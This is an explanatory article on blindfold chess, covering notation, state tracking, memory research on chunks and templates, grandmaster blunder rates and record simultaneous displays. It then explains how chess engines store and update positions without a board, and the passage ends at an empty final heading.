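# Blindfold Chess and the Difference Between Human and Machine Difficulty

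## What is blindfold chess, and why does it come up in arguments about AI?

Blindfold chess is chess played without seeing the board. The rules are the same as in ordinary chess. Someone calls out the opponent's moves, and the player replies to each one while keeping the whole position in mind. Masters have given public displays of it for centuries, often against several opponents at once, and audiences long thought it close to miraculous.

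Blindfold chess comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because it seems to be a clear example of a task that is very hard for people but no harder for a computer than ordinary chess. Whether the example holds depends on the program, because a chess program and a chatbot's language model handle an unseen board quite differently.

### How a game is played

According to the Internet Chess Club's help page *Blindfold* (2002), each player usually announces a move to a referee, who makes it on the opponent's board. Often only one side plays blind. In May 2015 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played blindfolded at an investment conference in New York against three people who could see their boards. ChessBase's *Carlsen blitzes blindfold clock simul* (2015) reports that two grandmasters made the moves he called out and told him his opponents' replies. He had a total of nine minutes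 for the three games. Hearst's *Carlsen's Blindfold Blitzkrieg* (2015) reports that he won all three without making an illegal move. His only slips were in giving the board number, and he corrected those himself.

Both players can also go without a board. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, the world's top two, drew a 15-minute game that way at a trade fair in Barcelona, as told in FIDE's *Carlsen and Nakamura dazzle Barcelona with blindfold chess show at ICE 2026* (2026). (FIDE is the international chess federation.)

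Blindfold chess doesn't require a blindfold. At the Melody Amber tournament in Monaco, according to The Independent's *Chess* column, players had a cursor and an empty board on a computer screen. The 2012 World Mind Games in Beijing used the same arrangement, and ChessBase's *Aronian and Hou Yifan win blindfold in Beijing* (2012) reports that players typed in their moves. FIDE's *Rules for SportAccord World Mind Games* (2012) gave each player 20 minutes plus 20 seconds a move and forbade them to write the moves down, which players in ordinary tournament games normally have to do. Players who entered an illegal move saw a message telling them to make another.

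FIDE also planned a backup procedure for computer failure, which shows how blindfold chess works. Out of the players' view, an arbiter keeps a written record of the game and an assistant plays the moves on a pocket set. A player points to two squares on an empty board and says the move aloud. If the player says "Rook takes d6" and there is nothing on d6 to take, the arbiter answers "Illegal move".

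A blindfold game always involves at least two versions of the position, the real one and the one in the player's head, and the player is in trouble once they differ. The American grandmaster Reuben Fine, playing blindfold against Herman Pilnik at ten seconds a move, misunderstood one of Pilnik's announcements. As a result, he lost a rook and, Hearst writes, the game.

### Reading the moves

Players announce moves in algebraic notation, which gives every square a name. The columns, called files, are lettered a to h from White's left, and the rows, called ranks, are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A capital letter stands for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight), and the square after it is where the piece lands. A move with no capital letter is a pawn move, and an x marks a capture.

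FIDE's Laws of Chess (2022) include a sample game that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6 3. d4 exd4 4. e5 Ne4.

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4: the pawn in front of the king goes two squares forward, from e2 to e4 | e5: the pawn opposite does the same, from e7 to e5, and the two pawns block each other |
| 2 | Nf3: a knight goes from g1 to f3 and attacks the pawn on e5 | Nf6: a knight goes from g8 to f6 and attacks the pawn on e4 |
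| 3 | d4: the pawn in front of the queen goes from d2 to d4 | exd4: Black's pawn on the e-file captures it and now stands on d4 |
| 4 | e5: White's pawn steps from e4 to e5, which Black's pawn has just left, and attacks the knight on f6 | Ne4: the knight escapes to e4, which White's pawn has just left |

A listener who hears only the calls has to keep track of the position to understand them. "e5" occurs twice, first for a black pawn and then for a white one. "Ne4" doesn't specify which knight is moving. Black has knights on b8 and f6, and only the one on f6 can reach e4, but the listener must know where both are to work that out. FIDE also accepts a longer form that includes the departure square, Nf6e4. Computer researchers often use a notation called UCI, which gives only the two squares, f6e4. The listener then knows where the piece came from but has to remember that it is a knight.

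### State and state tracking

What the player must carry from move to move is the state of the game, meaning everything needed to continue it. Most of the state is the placement of the pieces. After the four moves above, 31 pieces are left, since White has lost a pawn. The state also includes a few facts that nobody can read off the board, even with eyes open:

- Whose turn it is. Here it is White's.
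- Castling rights. Castling is a joint move of king and rook, and a player loses the right to it by moving the king, or loses it on one side by moving that side's rook. A king that steps out and back leaves the board looking as it did before, but the right has gone. In the example both sides still have all their rights.
- En passant rights. A pawn that advances two squares past an enemy pawn's line of capture can be taken as if it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move. The sample game goes on 5. Qxd4 d5, and White's pawn on e5 may now take the pawn on d5 by moving to d6. One move later it may not.
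- Move counters. A player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so somebody has to count.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, a test of how well neural networks follow chess games, write the state as 75 labels: one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for the rest. They leave out the list of earlier positions, which matters only for the rule that lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. (The players in Beijing could forget about that rule and the 50-move count, because the monitor alerted them to both.)

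State tracking is the job of working out the current state from the starting state and the moves. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, set it out as a repeated update. If S₀ is the starting position, aᵢ is the i-th move and δ stands for the rules of chess, then

Sᵢ = δ(Sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

Applying the rule once for each move gives the current state. Only one state is possible, because chess involves no chance and all the moves are known. But each state is built on the one before, so a mistake tends to persist. A player who mentally puts a bishop on the wrong square at move 10 will still have it there at move 20, unless something in the game exposes the error or removes the bishop.

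### Nothing is hidden

Blindfold chess is easy to confuse with games that actually hide information from the players. In Kriegspiel, a variant from 1899, each player sees only their own pieces. An umpire says whether an attempted move is legal and announces captures and checks, but does not tell players where their opponent has moved. In dark chess, which many people play online as Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to.

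Blindfold chess and Kriegspiel differ from the first move. White has 20 possible first moves. In Kriegspiel, Black learns only that White has moved, which leaves 20 possible positions that memory can't narrow down. In blindfold chess, Black hears "e4" and knows the exact position. A Kriegspiel player therefore has to guess and gather information, while a blindfold player has all the information but has to remember it and keep it up to date. The difference also matters for machines, because an ordinary chess program needs a complete position to work from and so can't play dark chess without changes.

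Chess for blind players is different from blindfold chess, although players announce their moves aloud in both. Unlike a blindfold player, a visually disabled player can check the position by touch at any time, because FIDE lets them use a special board with raised dark squares and pieces that peg into holes.

### A person, a chess engine and a language model

"Computer" is too loose a word for the comparison that follows from all this. Three kinds of player matter.

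A person playing blindfold chess hears the moves and must keep track of the position from memory. How much harder this makes the game depends heavily on how well the person plays.

A chess engine is a program written or trained only to play chess. Stockfish is the best-known example. An engine stores the state of the game explicitly in the computer's memory and updates it after every move. The board on the screen is for the human user.

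A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It has no built-in chessboard, but it can produce chess moves because games in notation are text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, a 2021 paper on models trained on chess games, gives an example in which the model receives six moves in UCI notation and then "f1", the square where a white bishop stands. The square the model predicts next is where it moves the bishop. If it predicts g1, it may have lost track of which piece is on f1, since a bishop can't move sideways. A language model that receives only the moves is therefore in much the same position as a blindfold player.

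The usual measure of how well any of them plays is the Elo rating, a number whose only meaning lies in the difference between two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the difference D between a player's rating and the opponent's predicts the player's average score per game. The standard formula, which appears in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae* (the ICU is the Irish Chess Union), comes to

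expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For example, the journalist Dylan Loeb McClain, who covered Carlsen's New York event, put two of his opponents, Paul Hoffman and J. Christopher Flowers, at about 1900 and 1600 in the comments under ChessBase's article. For this rating difference (D = 300), the formula gives Hoffman an expected score of 0.85, as does the conversion table of FIDE (2023). Over 100 games, Hoffman should score about 85 points against Flowers. An expected score is not the same as a chance of winning, because 85 points could mean 80 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses, or 70 wins and 30 draws. A rating also doesn't measure state tracking, since a beginner with a perfect memory would always know where the pieces were and would still lose.

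### The dispute

In June 2025, Expertium posted *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. Expertium (2025) disagreed with people who dismiss worries about very capable AI by saying that intelligence is not magic. He or she listed five people whose feats look like magic to most of us, including Carlsen, who played three people at once while blindfolded, and asked what a machine might do if human intelligence can already do this much. A commenter called Bunthut objected that blindfold chess is "not more difficult than normal chess for computers", and that the feat is therefore impressive only because a human brain performs it.

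That sounds decisive, and for a chess engine it is correct. But it runs several questions together.

How hard blindfold chess is depends on which computers and which people are meant. Bunthut's "computers" fits Stockfish, which has the board in memory whatever is on the screen. It does not obviously fit a language model, which is also a computer program but has to work out the position from a string of moves. "People" is similarly broad, since the Internet Chess Club says a blindfold game is "not very difficult" for most strong players, and another commenter on the post said much the same.

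Bunthut and Expertium also make different comparisons. Bunthut compares blindfold chess with ordinary chess for the same player, which isolates the effect of not seeing the board. That effect can be zero for a program whether it plays brilliantly or badly. Expertium compares Carlsen with the rest of us, and the New York display had difficulties besides the unseen board. There were three games, the clock was running, and the moves arrived in whatever order the opponents made them. Hearst thought it was probably the hardest display of its kind anyone had attempted. For a language model, it isn't clear what the sighted game would be. Someone would have to choose one, for instance by giving the model a written diagram of the position before each move.

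The same blindfold performance can support different conclusions depending on who or what is playing. Carlsen's three wins over amateurs added little to what people already knew about his chess strength. They were evidence of memory and long familiarity with the game, because a person cannot play this way without both. When an engine does the same thing, it is evidence only that its programmers stored a board, and another commenter on the post pointed out that engines can beat several people at once without being smarter than Carlsen. A language model that played a long, unfamiliar game from the moves alone, without ever losing track of a piece, would be a more interesting case because nobody gave it a board.

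## Why is blindfold chess hard for people, and how much harder is it for masters?

A chess game starts with 32 pieces on the board, and people can hold only a few separate things in short-term memory, though psychologists disagree about how few. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Waters and Gobet tested a computer model of chess memory called CHREST, which holds three visual items at a time. CHREST takes about eight seconds to store a new pattern in long-term memory, and images in its "mind's eye" fade within about a quarter of a second unless refreshed.

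These limits would make blindfold chess impossible for a player who remembered every piece separately. Such a player could remember a knight on f3, a pawn on e4 and a bishop on c4, but not the other 29 pieces.

### Chunks

Strong players get around the limit by remembering pieces in groups. After White castles on the king's side, the king usually stands on g1 and the rook on f1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, with a knight on f3. Someone who has seen this arrangement thousands of times can remember the six pieces as one unit, which psychologists call a chunk. The details stay in long-term memory and short-term memory holds only a pointer to them, so a player can keep track of 18 pieces with three chunks of this size.

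The evidence comes from memory tests rather than games. According to Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, the Dutch master and psychologist Adrian de Groot showed positions for a few seconds to four players, including himself and the former world champion Max Euwe. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet (2003) writes that skilled players can memorize such positions almost perfectly. De Groot also found that when choosing a move, world-class players didn't consider many more options than weaker experts, but they noticed the promising ones much sooner. He thought Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

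In 1973 the American psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test and added positions with randomly scattered pieces. A master, a Class A player (a good club player, rated between 1800 and 2000) and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. With positions of about 25 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. With the random positions, all three placed only a few pieces correctly. The master's advantage disappeared, which implies that it did not come from a generally better memory.

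Chunks also seem to include the squares the pieces stand on. Waters and Gobet showed 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, positions in which every piece sat on a corner where four squares meet. The pieces kept their places relative to each other, but the players remembered far fewer of them. Waters and Gobet think people must mentally move each piece back to the middle of its square before they recognize anything. In their simulation of this test, a version of CHREST with about 300,000 chunks recalled 44.8% of a game position, and a version with about 1,000 chunks recalled 23.7%. For positions in which both the pieces and their places were random, the figures fell to 10.7% and 4.1%. A large store of chunks still helped a little, presumably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

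Outside chess, masters don't remember things unusually well. *Chess as a Behavioral Model for Cognitive Skill Research* (Mechner, 2010), a review of Eliot Hearst and John Knott's book on blindfold chess, lists this among the book's findings. It applies even to people who can play many blindfold games at once. After Richard Réti set a record of 29 blindfold games in São Paulo in 1925, he left his briefcase behind and remarked on his poor memory.

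### Templates

Chunks alone don't explain how anyone remembers several positions. If each position is stored as several chunks and short-term memory holds only a few, a second position should push out the first. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions for five seconds each, and the experts recalled more pieces than this limit allows. One master practised until he could rebuild nine positions, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

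Gobet and Simon explained this with a larger structure called a template, a chunk that a player has met so often that it has grown into a pattern for most of the board. It has a fixed core for the pieces that are always there and slots for the details that vary, so a whole position can take up one place in short-term memory. Campitelli and Gobet (2005) write in *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* that Chase and Simon had also underestimated how quickly experts store things in long-term memory. Templates speed up this storage because filling a slot takes only about a quarter of a second.

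Campitelli and Gobet apply the theory to blindfold chess. For a game that begins 1. e4 c5, it works roughly like this:

1. The player starts with a template for the starting position.
2. The call "e4" leads along a stored link to a template for the position after that move, and "c5" leads to another. The player doesn't have to rebuild anything piece by piece.
3. When the game departs from what the player knows, the nearest template still supplies most of the position. The player puts the differences into its slots.
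4. The player also makes each move in the mind's eye. CHREST allows 100 milliseconds to start a move and 50 for each square, so a bishop takes 300 milliseconds to go from f1 to b5. The new position may contain chunks that the player recognizes, and these may suggest a reply.
5. As the game gets further from familiar positions, the player relies more on the fading image, and mistakes creep in.

Someone with few templates reaches the last step after a handful of moves, while a master gets much further into the game before reaching it.

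### What players say they have in mind

Skilled blindfold players often don't picture a realistic board, although most people imagine that they do. The French psychologist Alfred Binet sent well-known players a questionnaire in the 1890s and found that the skilled ones didn't picture the colour or style of the pieces. Mechner counts about fourteen blindfold champions in Hearst and Knott's book who describe something similar. They speak of "only relationships" or "lines of force", and many say they have no mental image at all. Hearst and Knott (2009) add in *Book Excerpt*, the introduction to their book, that better players are less likely to visualize real pieces and squares.

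Players differ over whether an empty board helps. George Koltanowski, who once held the record for simultaneous blindfold games, found it useful, but Reuben Fine found it more of a hindrance. Knott reports in *Timur Gareyev and Blindfold Chess* that Gareyev, the grandmaster who played 48 blindfold games at once in 2016, told a newspaper that he thinks of the board but mostly of the active pieces.

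Mechner, who has played blindfold displays himself, argues that nobody has inner pictures in the ordinary sense. You can search a real chessboard for details you hadn't noticed, such as a scratch on a rook or where the light is coming from, but you can't do this with a remembered board. He concludes that blindfold players recall concepts, such as "the queens are still on", and that the feeling of seeing a picture is an illusion.

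This argument relies on people's reports of their own thinking, which psychologists usually treat as weak evidence, as Mechner acknowledges. Experiments by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, which Campitelli and Gobet summarize, support part of it. He and Virpi Kalakoski replaced the pieces on the screen with dots, and players followed the game about as well as before. The players evidently needed to know where a piece was moving and could work out which piece it was.

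But Saariluoma also found that blindfold chess depends mainly on visual and spatial memory, and little on verbal memory. A second task involving shapes and positions makes it harder for a player to take in a game. The champions may therefore be right that they have no picture in mind, but they may still be using a spatial layout, more like a diagram of which pieces attack which than a photograph.

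### Following a game from its moves

State tracking differs from remembering a position seen for five seconds. Saariluoma tested it directly by dictating games. Masters remembered the positions almost perfectly when the moves came from a real game, and they also did well when the moves were random but legal. Their performance collapsed when he also allowed illegal moves.

Chunks may explain this. A game of random legal moves starts from the normal position and changes it only gradually, so familiar groups of pieces survive for a while. Illegal moves break them up much faster. In another experiment, Saariluoma and Kalakoski swapped the two halves of the board, which also hurt memory badly even though the number of pieces stayed the same.

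A spatial task makes players forget the position if it interrupts them while they are hearing the moves, but does little harm to their memory if it comes afterwards. Saariluoma argued that the position is in long-term memory by then. A later task still makes it harder to find a good move, because players have to visualize future positions.

Campitelli and Gobet ran two experiments. In the first, eight masters and eight Class A players from Argentina followed two games at once on a computer screen. The screen showed only the piece that was moving, for one second on its old square and two seconds on its new one. After 5, 15 and 25 moves by each side, the players tried to rebuild both positions.

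The groups hardly differed at 5 moves, as the theory predicts for familiar openings, but then the Class A players fell behind. Together, the players misplaced 1.7% of the pieces at 5 moves, 15.5% at 15 moves and 30% at 25 moves. Averaged over the three tests, the masters misplaced 6% and the Class A players 25.5%. At the end, the masters could reconstruct 86.4% of the moves and the Class A players 41.1%.

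Campitelli and Gobet also filled the screen with irrelevant pieces in some trials. These pieces had no effect when they stayed still. In the second experiment, with stronger players, the irrelevant position changed during the game, and the share of pieces players placed correctly was about 15 to 17 percentage points lower. Whether the position changed 5 times or 50 made little difference. Campitelli and Gobet think players use the board on the screen to refresh their memory of the game and can ignore what it shows only if nothing new appears.

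The mistakes in the second experiment are the best evidence for templates. When players misplaced a piece, they most often put it where it had stood earlier in the same game. They seldom mixed up the two games, which should have happened more often if they had stored each position as loose chunks. But nobody in these experiments had to choose a move, so the results can't show how much worse people play without a board.

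### How many extra mistakes do grandmasters make?

The Melody Amber tournament in Monaco provided a good test of that. Each year twelve leading grandmasters met each other twice, once in a rapid game with the board in view and once blindfold at about the same speed. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used the tournaments of 1993 to 1998 for a study published in 2003. They added classical games between the same players, in which a move took about three minutes on average instead of less than 30 seconds. Then they had a strong chess program look for blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. (Programs score a position in pawns, so losing a knight for nothing costs about three.)

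Gobet reports that the grandmasters in Chabris and Hearst's study blundered 5.02 times per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 times in rapid games and 7.63 times in blindfold games. Classical games had significantly fewer blunders than the other two kinds, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically significant. The pattern held when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger mistakes. Having less time to think added more blunders per 1,000 moves (1.83) than not seeing the board did (0.78).

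This finding surprised the grandmaster Veljko Jeremic and his colleagues Vukmirovic and Radojicic. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (2010) checked the same Monaco games with a newer program, Rybka 3, and then analysed the tournaments of 2002 to 2007, leaving out blunders that didn't affect the game's result. Each period had 396 pairs of games, with a rapid game and a blindfold game between the same opponents in each pair.

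| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | not studied | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | not studied | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In the later period, the grandmasters made 44% more blunders per move in blindfold games, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .001).

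The older games are less clear-cut than either paper suggests. Jeremic and colleagues present their new analysis of these games as agreeing with Chabris and Hearst, and the number of blunders per game does not differ significantly (0.64 against 0.75, p = .108). But blindfold games were about three moves shorter, which left less room for blunders, and the difference per move is also significant in these games (p = .035). Chabris and Hearst found a gap in the same direction, so their result is better read as a failure to detect a small effect than as proof that there wasn't one.

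The gap widened from the first period to the second mainly because rapid play improved. Blunders in rapid games fell from 7.21 to 5.84 per 1,000 moves, while the smaller fall in blindfold blunders could have been due to chance. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that grandmasters had got used to playing fast after FIDE shortened the time limits for most tournaments in 2000.

Even the larger estimate amounts to only one extra blunder in about 390 moves. Playing blindfold may weaken a grandmaster's play more than this suggests, because a blunder count includes only gross mistakes. Gobet points out that top players lose more games through accumulated small errors than through blunders, and that they may have played more cautiously when they couldn't see the board. The blindfold players also had ten extra seconds a move, although that was meant for typing.

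### Recognition or calculation?

Chabris and Hearst's wider question was whether chess skill consists mainly of recognizing patterns or of searching ahead through possible moves. Grandmasters made more blunders when they had less time to search, which Chabris and Hearst took as evidence that search mattered more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

In an unpublished reply, Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The grandmasters had less than a sixth of the time for each move but made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that if their strength depended mainly on search, losing so much time should have caused far more blunders. Recognition would suffer less because it takes very little time.

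An earlier study supports his reply. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual strength against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. But Gobet concedes that nobody can say whether 36.5% is a lot without a theory that predicts a number, or figures for weaker players. He also faults the statistics, because Chabris and Hearst treated blunders as independent when one may well lead to another. All of them agree that grandmasters use both recognition and search.

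Masters play only slightly worse blindfold, which fits Gobet's account. In template theory, a player can recognize a pattern in an imagined position as well as in a visible one, and recognizing it brings moves to mind in the usual way. A player who relied on inspecting the board afresh every turn would play much worse without seeing it.

### Playing many boards at once

The most famous blindfold feats involve dozens of games, and the usual measure of them is simply the number of boards. Knott gives these figures for the last three generally accepted records:

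| Player | Year | Boards | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel Najdorf, São Paulo | 1947 | 45 | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| Marc Lang, Sontheim an der Brenz | 2011 | 46 | 25 | 19 | 2 |
| Timur Gareyev, Las Vegas | 2016 | 48 | 35 | 7 | 6 |

In Budapest in 1960, János Flesch of Hungary played 52 opponents, more than Najdorf's 45. He won 31 games, drew 3 and lost 18. But the organizers let him recite the moves of games in progress, many games were very short, and the whole display took about five hours, compared with nearly 24 for Najdorf's. In 2009, Hearst and Knott still considered Najdorf the rightful record holder. Koltanowski suspected that Najdorf had been able to look at the written moves, but later historians accept Najdorf's record.

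These displays have no strict international rules, so the number of boards is a poor measure of how difficult a display was. Knott could find ratings for 36 of Gareyev's 48 opponents or teams. The ratings averaged 1565, and the lowest was 328. One of the other 12 lost three pieces in the first eight moves. In earlier displays of 27 and 33 boards, Gareyev had started the games in waves, so many of the first games were nearly over when the last began. He accepted that he couldn't do this in a record attempt.

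A player with 48 blindfold games has to recall the right position before updating it, whereas a player with one game never has to leave the position. Gareyev averaged about 45 seconds a move, so while all 48 games were still going, he returned to each one about every 36 minutes, after moving in the 47 others.

In Campitelli and Gobet's experiment, players made almost no mistakes in the opening and more as the game went on. But many of the great blindfold players said that the opening was the worst part of large displays, because the games still looked alike. Games become easier to tell apart as their positions diverge.

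Most of Gareyev's techniques deal with this problem. He usually took Black on about half the boards, which halves the number of games that can be confused with each other. In a ten-board display in Stockholm he played a wide range of openings, including some very odd ones. After making a move, he sometimes paused for 20 seconds or even two minutes to fix the position in his mind before going to the next board. He also liked to hear opponents call their own moves, since a raspy voice could remind him which opening that opponent was playing.

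When the technique fails, chess strength doesn't help much. In Las Vegas, Gareyev, a grandmaster with a FIDE rating above 2600, lost to an opponent rated 632. Her unusual early moves confused him, and he could not connect the game to an opening he knew. He announced several illegal moves, and by the time he had worked out where everything was, he was a piece down.

Fatigue adds to the difficulty. Gareyev's display lasted about 19 hours, and one opponent, Andrew McGregor, resigned at 3:30 a.m. in a position that was probably a draw. Najdorf once played 250 sighted games at once in 11 hours, or under three minutes a game, while his 45 blindfold games took about half an hour each. Alexander Alekhine, whom Hearst and Knott consider the best blindfold player of all time, said that some memory errors were unavoidable in such displays and that his play in them was far below his usual standard. The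 Soviet Union banned blindfold displays in 1930 as a danger to health.

### Can every good player do it?

Strong players often treat a single blindfold game as nothing special. The Russian grandmaster Peter Svidler, who walks around during tournament games and analyses in his head, said in 1997 that anyone who doesn't know where the pieces stand isn't a chess player. Mechner writes that most masters can play blindfold, and the Internet Chess Club takes a similar view.

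The claim is true of masters. They rely on knowledge they already have from ordinary chess, and they practise something close to blindfold play whenever they think several moves ahead, because the position they are thinking about isn't on the board.

Good players below master level are much less reliable at blindfold chess. The Class A players in Campitelli and Gobet's first experiment had an average national rating of 1885, which would make them strong members of most clubs, but they still misplaced a quarter of the pieces. Another Class A player who tried out the second experiment couldn't do it at all, so Campitelli and Gobet recruited stronger players. The experiments were harder than an ordinary blindfold game. The players had to follow two strangers' games at three seconds a move, whereas in their own game they would have chosen half the moves and had time to go over the position. Saariluoma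 and Kalakoski found that weaker players improve when they have more time, though they don't catch up with stronger ones. Many Class A players could probably get through one slow blindfold game, but these experiments don't show that they could play it well.

People who don't play chess do even worse, though not because their imaginations are weaker. In a 1992 experiment that Waters and Gobet describe, players and non-players closed their eyes and followed spoken directions such as "up" and "left". Chess skill made no difference when they imagined a spot moving on a plain grid of 64 squares, but non-players made more errors when they imagined a chess piece on a chessboard. The chess players, however, found it hard to imagine a bishop moving sideways.

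Chess players and researchers disagree about whether blindfold practice also improves ordinary chess. Many coaches recommend it, and Jonathan Tisdall gave it much of the credit for his grandmaster title. Gobet suspects that people can play blindfold mostly because they have already learned so many chunks and templates from ordinary chess. On either view, the ability comes from training in chess, and a good general memory can't replace that training.

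How hard blindfold chess is for people, measured by how often they fail or how long they need, depends on the player and the number of boards. The grandmasters in Monaco made one extra blunder in every few hundred moves when they could not see the board. A person who has just learned the rules would probably lose track of the position before the opening was over.

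## Why does a chess program need no visible board?

The memory limits that make blindfold chess hard for people don't apply to a chess engine. A whole position fits in a few dozen bytes of computer memory and stays there until the program changes it.

### How an engine stores a position

Each of the 64 squares holds one of six kinds of white piece, one of six kinds of black piece, or nothing, which makes 13 possibilities. Four binary digits, or bits, have 16 possible settings, so four bits can describe a square. The whole board takes 64 × 4 = 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is roughly a hundredth of what a printed page of text takes.

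The rest of the state needs even less memory: 16 bits, or two bytes. One bit records whose turn it is, and four record the castling rights, one for each side of the board for each player. Another four record the en passant right, which has nine possible values (none, or one of the eight files). The last seven can count to 127, which covers the 100 half-moves (single moves by one player) in the 50-move rule. Walker and Lyons also include the move number in the state, but it doesn't affect which moves are legal.

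Engines also have to detect when a position repeats. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the usual method. The programmer assigns a random 64-bit number to every combination of piece and square, and a few more to the turn, castling rights and en passant rights. The program combines the numbers that apply to a position into a single 64-bit key, which serves as its fingerprint. Because no earlier position can recur after a capture or a pawn move, the program needs to store only about 100 keys at a time, which take up 800 bytes.

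Most modern engines use more than this minimum because the extra memory makes them faster. They usually store the position as a set of bitboards, which are 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square. The engine keeps one bitboard for each kind of piece in each color. The one for black knights has a 1 for every square with a black knight and a 0 everywhere else. The twelve bitboards take 96 bytes, three times as much as the compact version, but a processor that handles 64 bits at once can work on the whole board in a single operation.

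Regan gives the example of a white rook on b2. If a1 is bit 0, b1 is bit 1 and so on up to h8, the rook is on bit 9. On an otherwise empty second rank, it can reach a2 (bit 8) and c2 to h2 (bits 10 to 15). Suppose another white piece moves to e2 (bit 12). The program subtracts 1 from 2¹², which gives a number with 1s in bits 0 to 11 only, and keeps the rook's moves that match those 1s. The rook can now reach only a2, c2 and d2 along the rank. The calculation takes two processor cycles, less than a billionth of a second on an ordinary computer.

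### Making a move

When a move arrives, the engine updates the stored state. In the sample game from FIDE's laws, Black's fourth move is Ne4, or f6e4 in UCI notation. It changes the state as follows:

| Part of the state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| f6 | black knight | empty |
| e4 | empty | black knight |
| Side to move | Black | White |
| Castling rights | all four | all four |
| En passant right | none | none |
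| Half-moves since a capture or pawn move | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows need only two lines of code in the simple engine described in *Make Move*, a set of programmer's notes. One line copies the contents of the old square to the new one, and the other empties the old square.

A few moves need extra steps. Castling changes four squares instead of two and cancels that player's castling rights. If White answers 5...d5 by capturing en passant, the pawn goes from e5 to d6, but the program must also empty d5, where the captured pawn stood. People easily forget these rules, but once a programmer has coded them correctly, the engine applies them correctly in every game.

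With bitboards, moving the knight means flipping two bits, 45 for f6 and 28 for e4. Flipping them again takes the move back. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Make Move*, an engine cannot undo every change this way. Once a king has moved, the board doesn't show whether it had the right to castle before. Stockfish's source code therefore includes a record of the castling rights, the en passant square and the 50-move count, which the program uses when it takes a move back.

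An engine's stored position doesn't fade the way a mental image does. The engine also stores random positions, which masters find hard to remember, as reliably as familiar ones, because any arrangement of pieces fits in the same 32 bytes.

### Where the computation goes

Engines choose a move by trying out possible continuations, so they constantly take back moves. Regan divides an engine into three parts: one represents the position and generates legal moves, one scores positions numerically, and one searches ahead. Nearly all the work is in scoring and searching.

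A typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves. If an engine searched every line six half-moves ahead, with 35 moves at each step, it would reach 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Engines avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level and is now checking a second move. If the first reply it tries wins a rook for the opponent, the engine can reject the second move without checking the other replies. At best, this reduces the 35 branches at each step to about 6, so six half-moves come to about 47,000 positions. Modern engines also search unpromising moves less deeply, which reduces the effective number of branches at each step to below 2. This can make them miss good moves, but it lets them search much further ahead.

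Regan gave Stockfish 8 the position that a test's designers considered their hardest. On one core of an eight-year-old PC, the program settled on the right move within 20 seconds, at a nominal depth of 26 half-moves. Even with slightly fewer than two branches per half-move, a search that deep covers millions of positions.

A chess engine updates its stored position for each move it tries, just as it does for a move in the actual game. The opponent's real move is one update among millions. The other positions never appear on a board, so the engine works without a visible board even when there is one on the screen.

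### Forty-eight boards

The piece placement for all 48 boards of Timur Gareyev's record display takes 48 × 32 = 1,536 bytes, or 1.5 kilobytes, about as much as 250 words of plain text. Adding the rights, the counters and a full set of repetition keys for every game brings the total to about 40 kilobytes.

A program also can't mix up the games, as long as it stores each one separately in memory. Gareyev had to make his games look different, but an engine can keep 48 identical positions apart as easily as 48 different ones.

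Choosing the moves takes more work. Forty-eight games need 48 searches per round, so an engine that searches for one second per move takes 48 seconds to complete a round. If it had to finish the round in one second, each game would get one forty-eighth of the time. With slightly fewer than two branches per half-move, the engine would then search about six fewer half-moves ahead in each game.

Playing 48 games at once on one computer would weaken a chess program's play because it could not search as deeply in each game. Regan reports that Ken Thompson tested the engine Belle against itself and found that each extra half-move of search depth was worth about 200 Elo points, though later experiments found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. But the program would lose the same strength if all 48 boards were visible, and more computers would make up for the loss.

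### Remembering the position is not playing well

Belle's strength varied by hundreds of rating points with search depth, although its stored position was equally accurate at every depth. Chess programs have also become stronger over time without storing the position more accurately. In 1978 the program Chess 4.7 scored only 1½ points in its match against David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster). In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament. Pocket Fritz was much stronger, although Chess 4.7 already had a complete record of the board.

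Chess programs have improved through better software as well as faster hardware. Regan describes an experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat an engine from ten years earlier running on hardware 50 times as fast. The newer engine searched and scored positions better.

People use the same chunks and templates to remember a position and to choose a move. A chess engine uses separate code for each task, so it can store positions perfectly and still choose moves very badly.

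### Why "blindfold" means nothing to an engine

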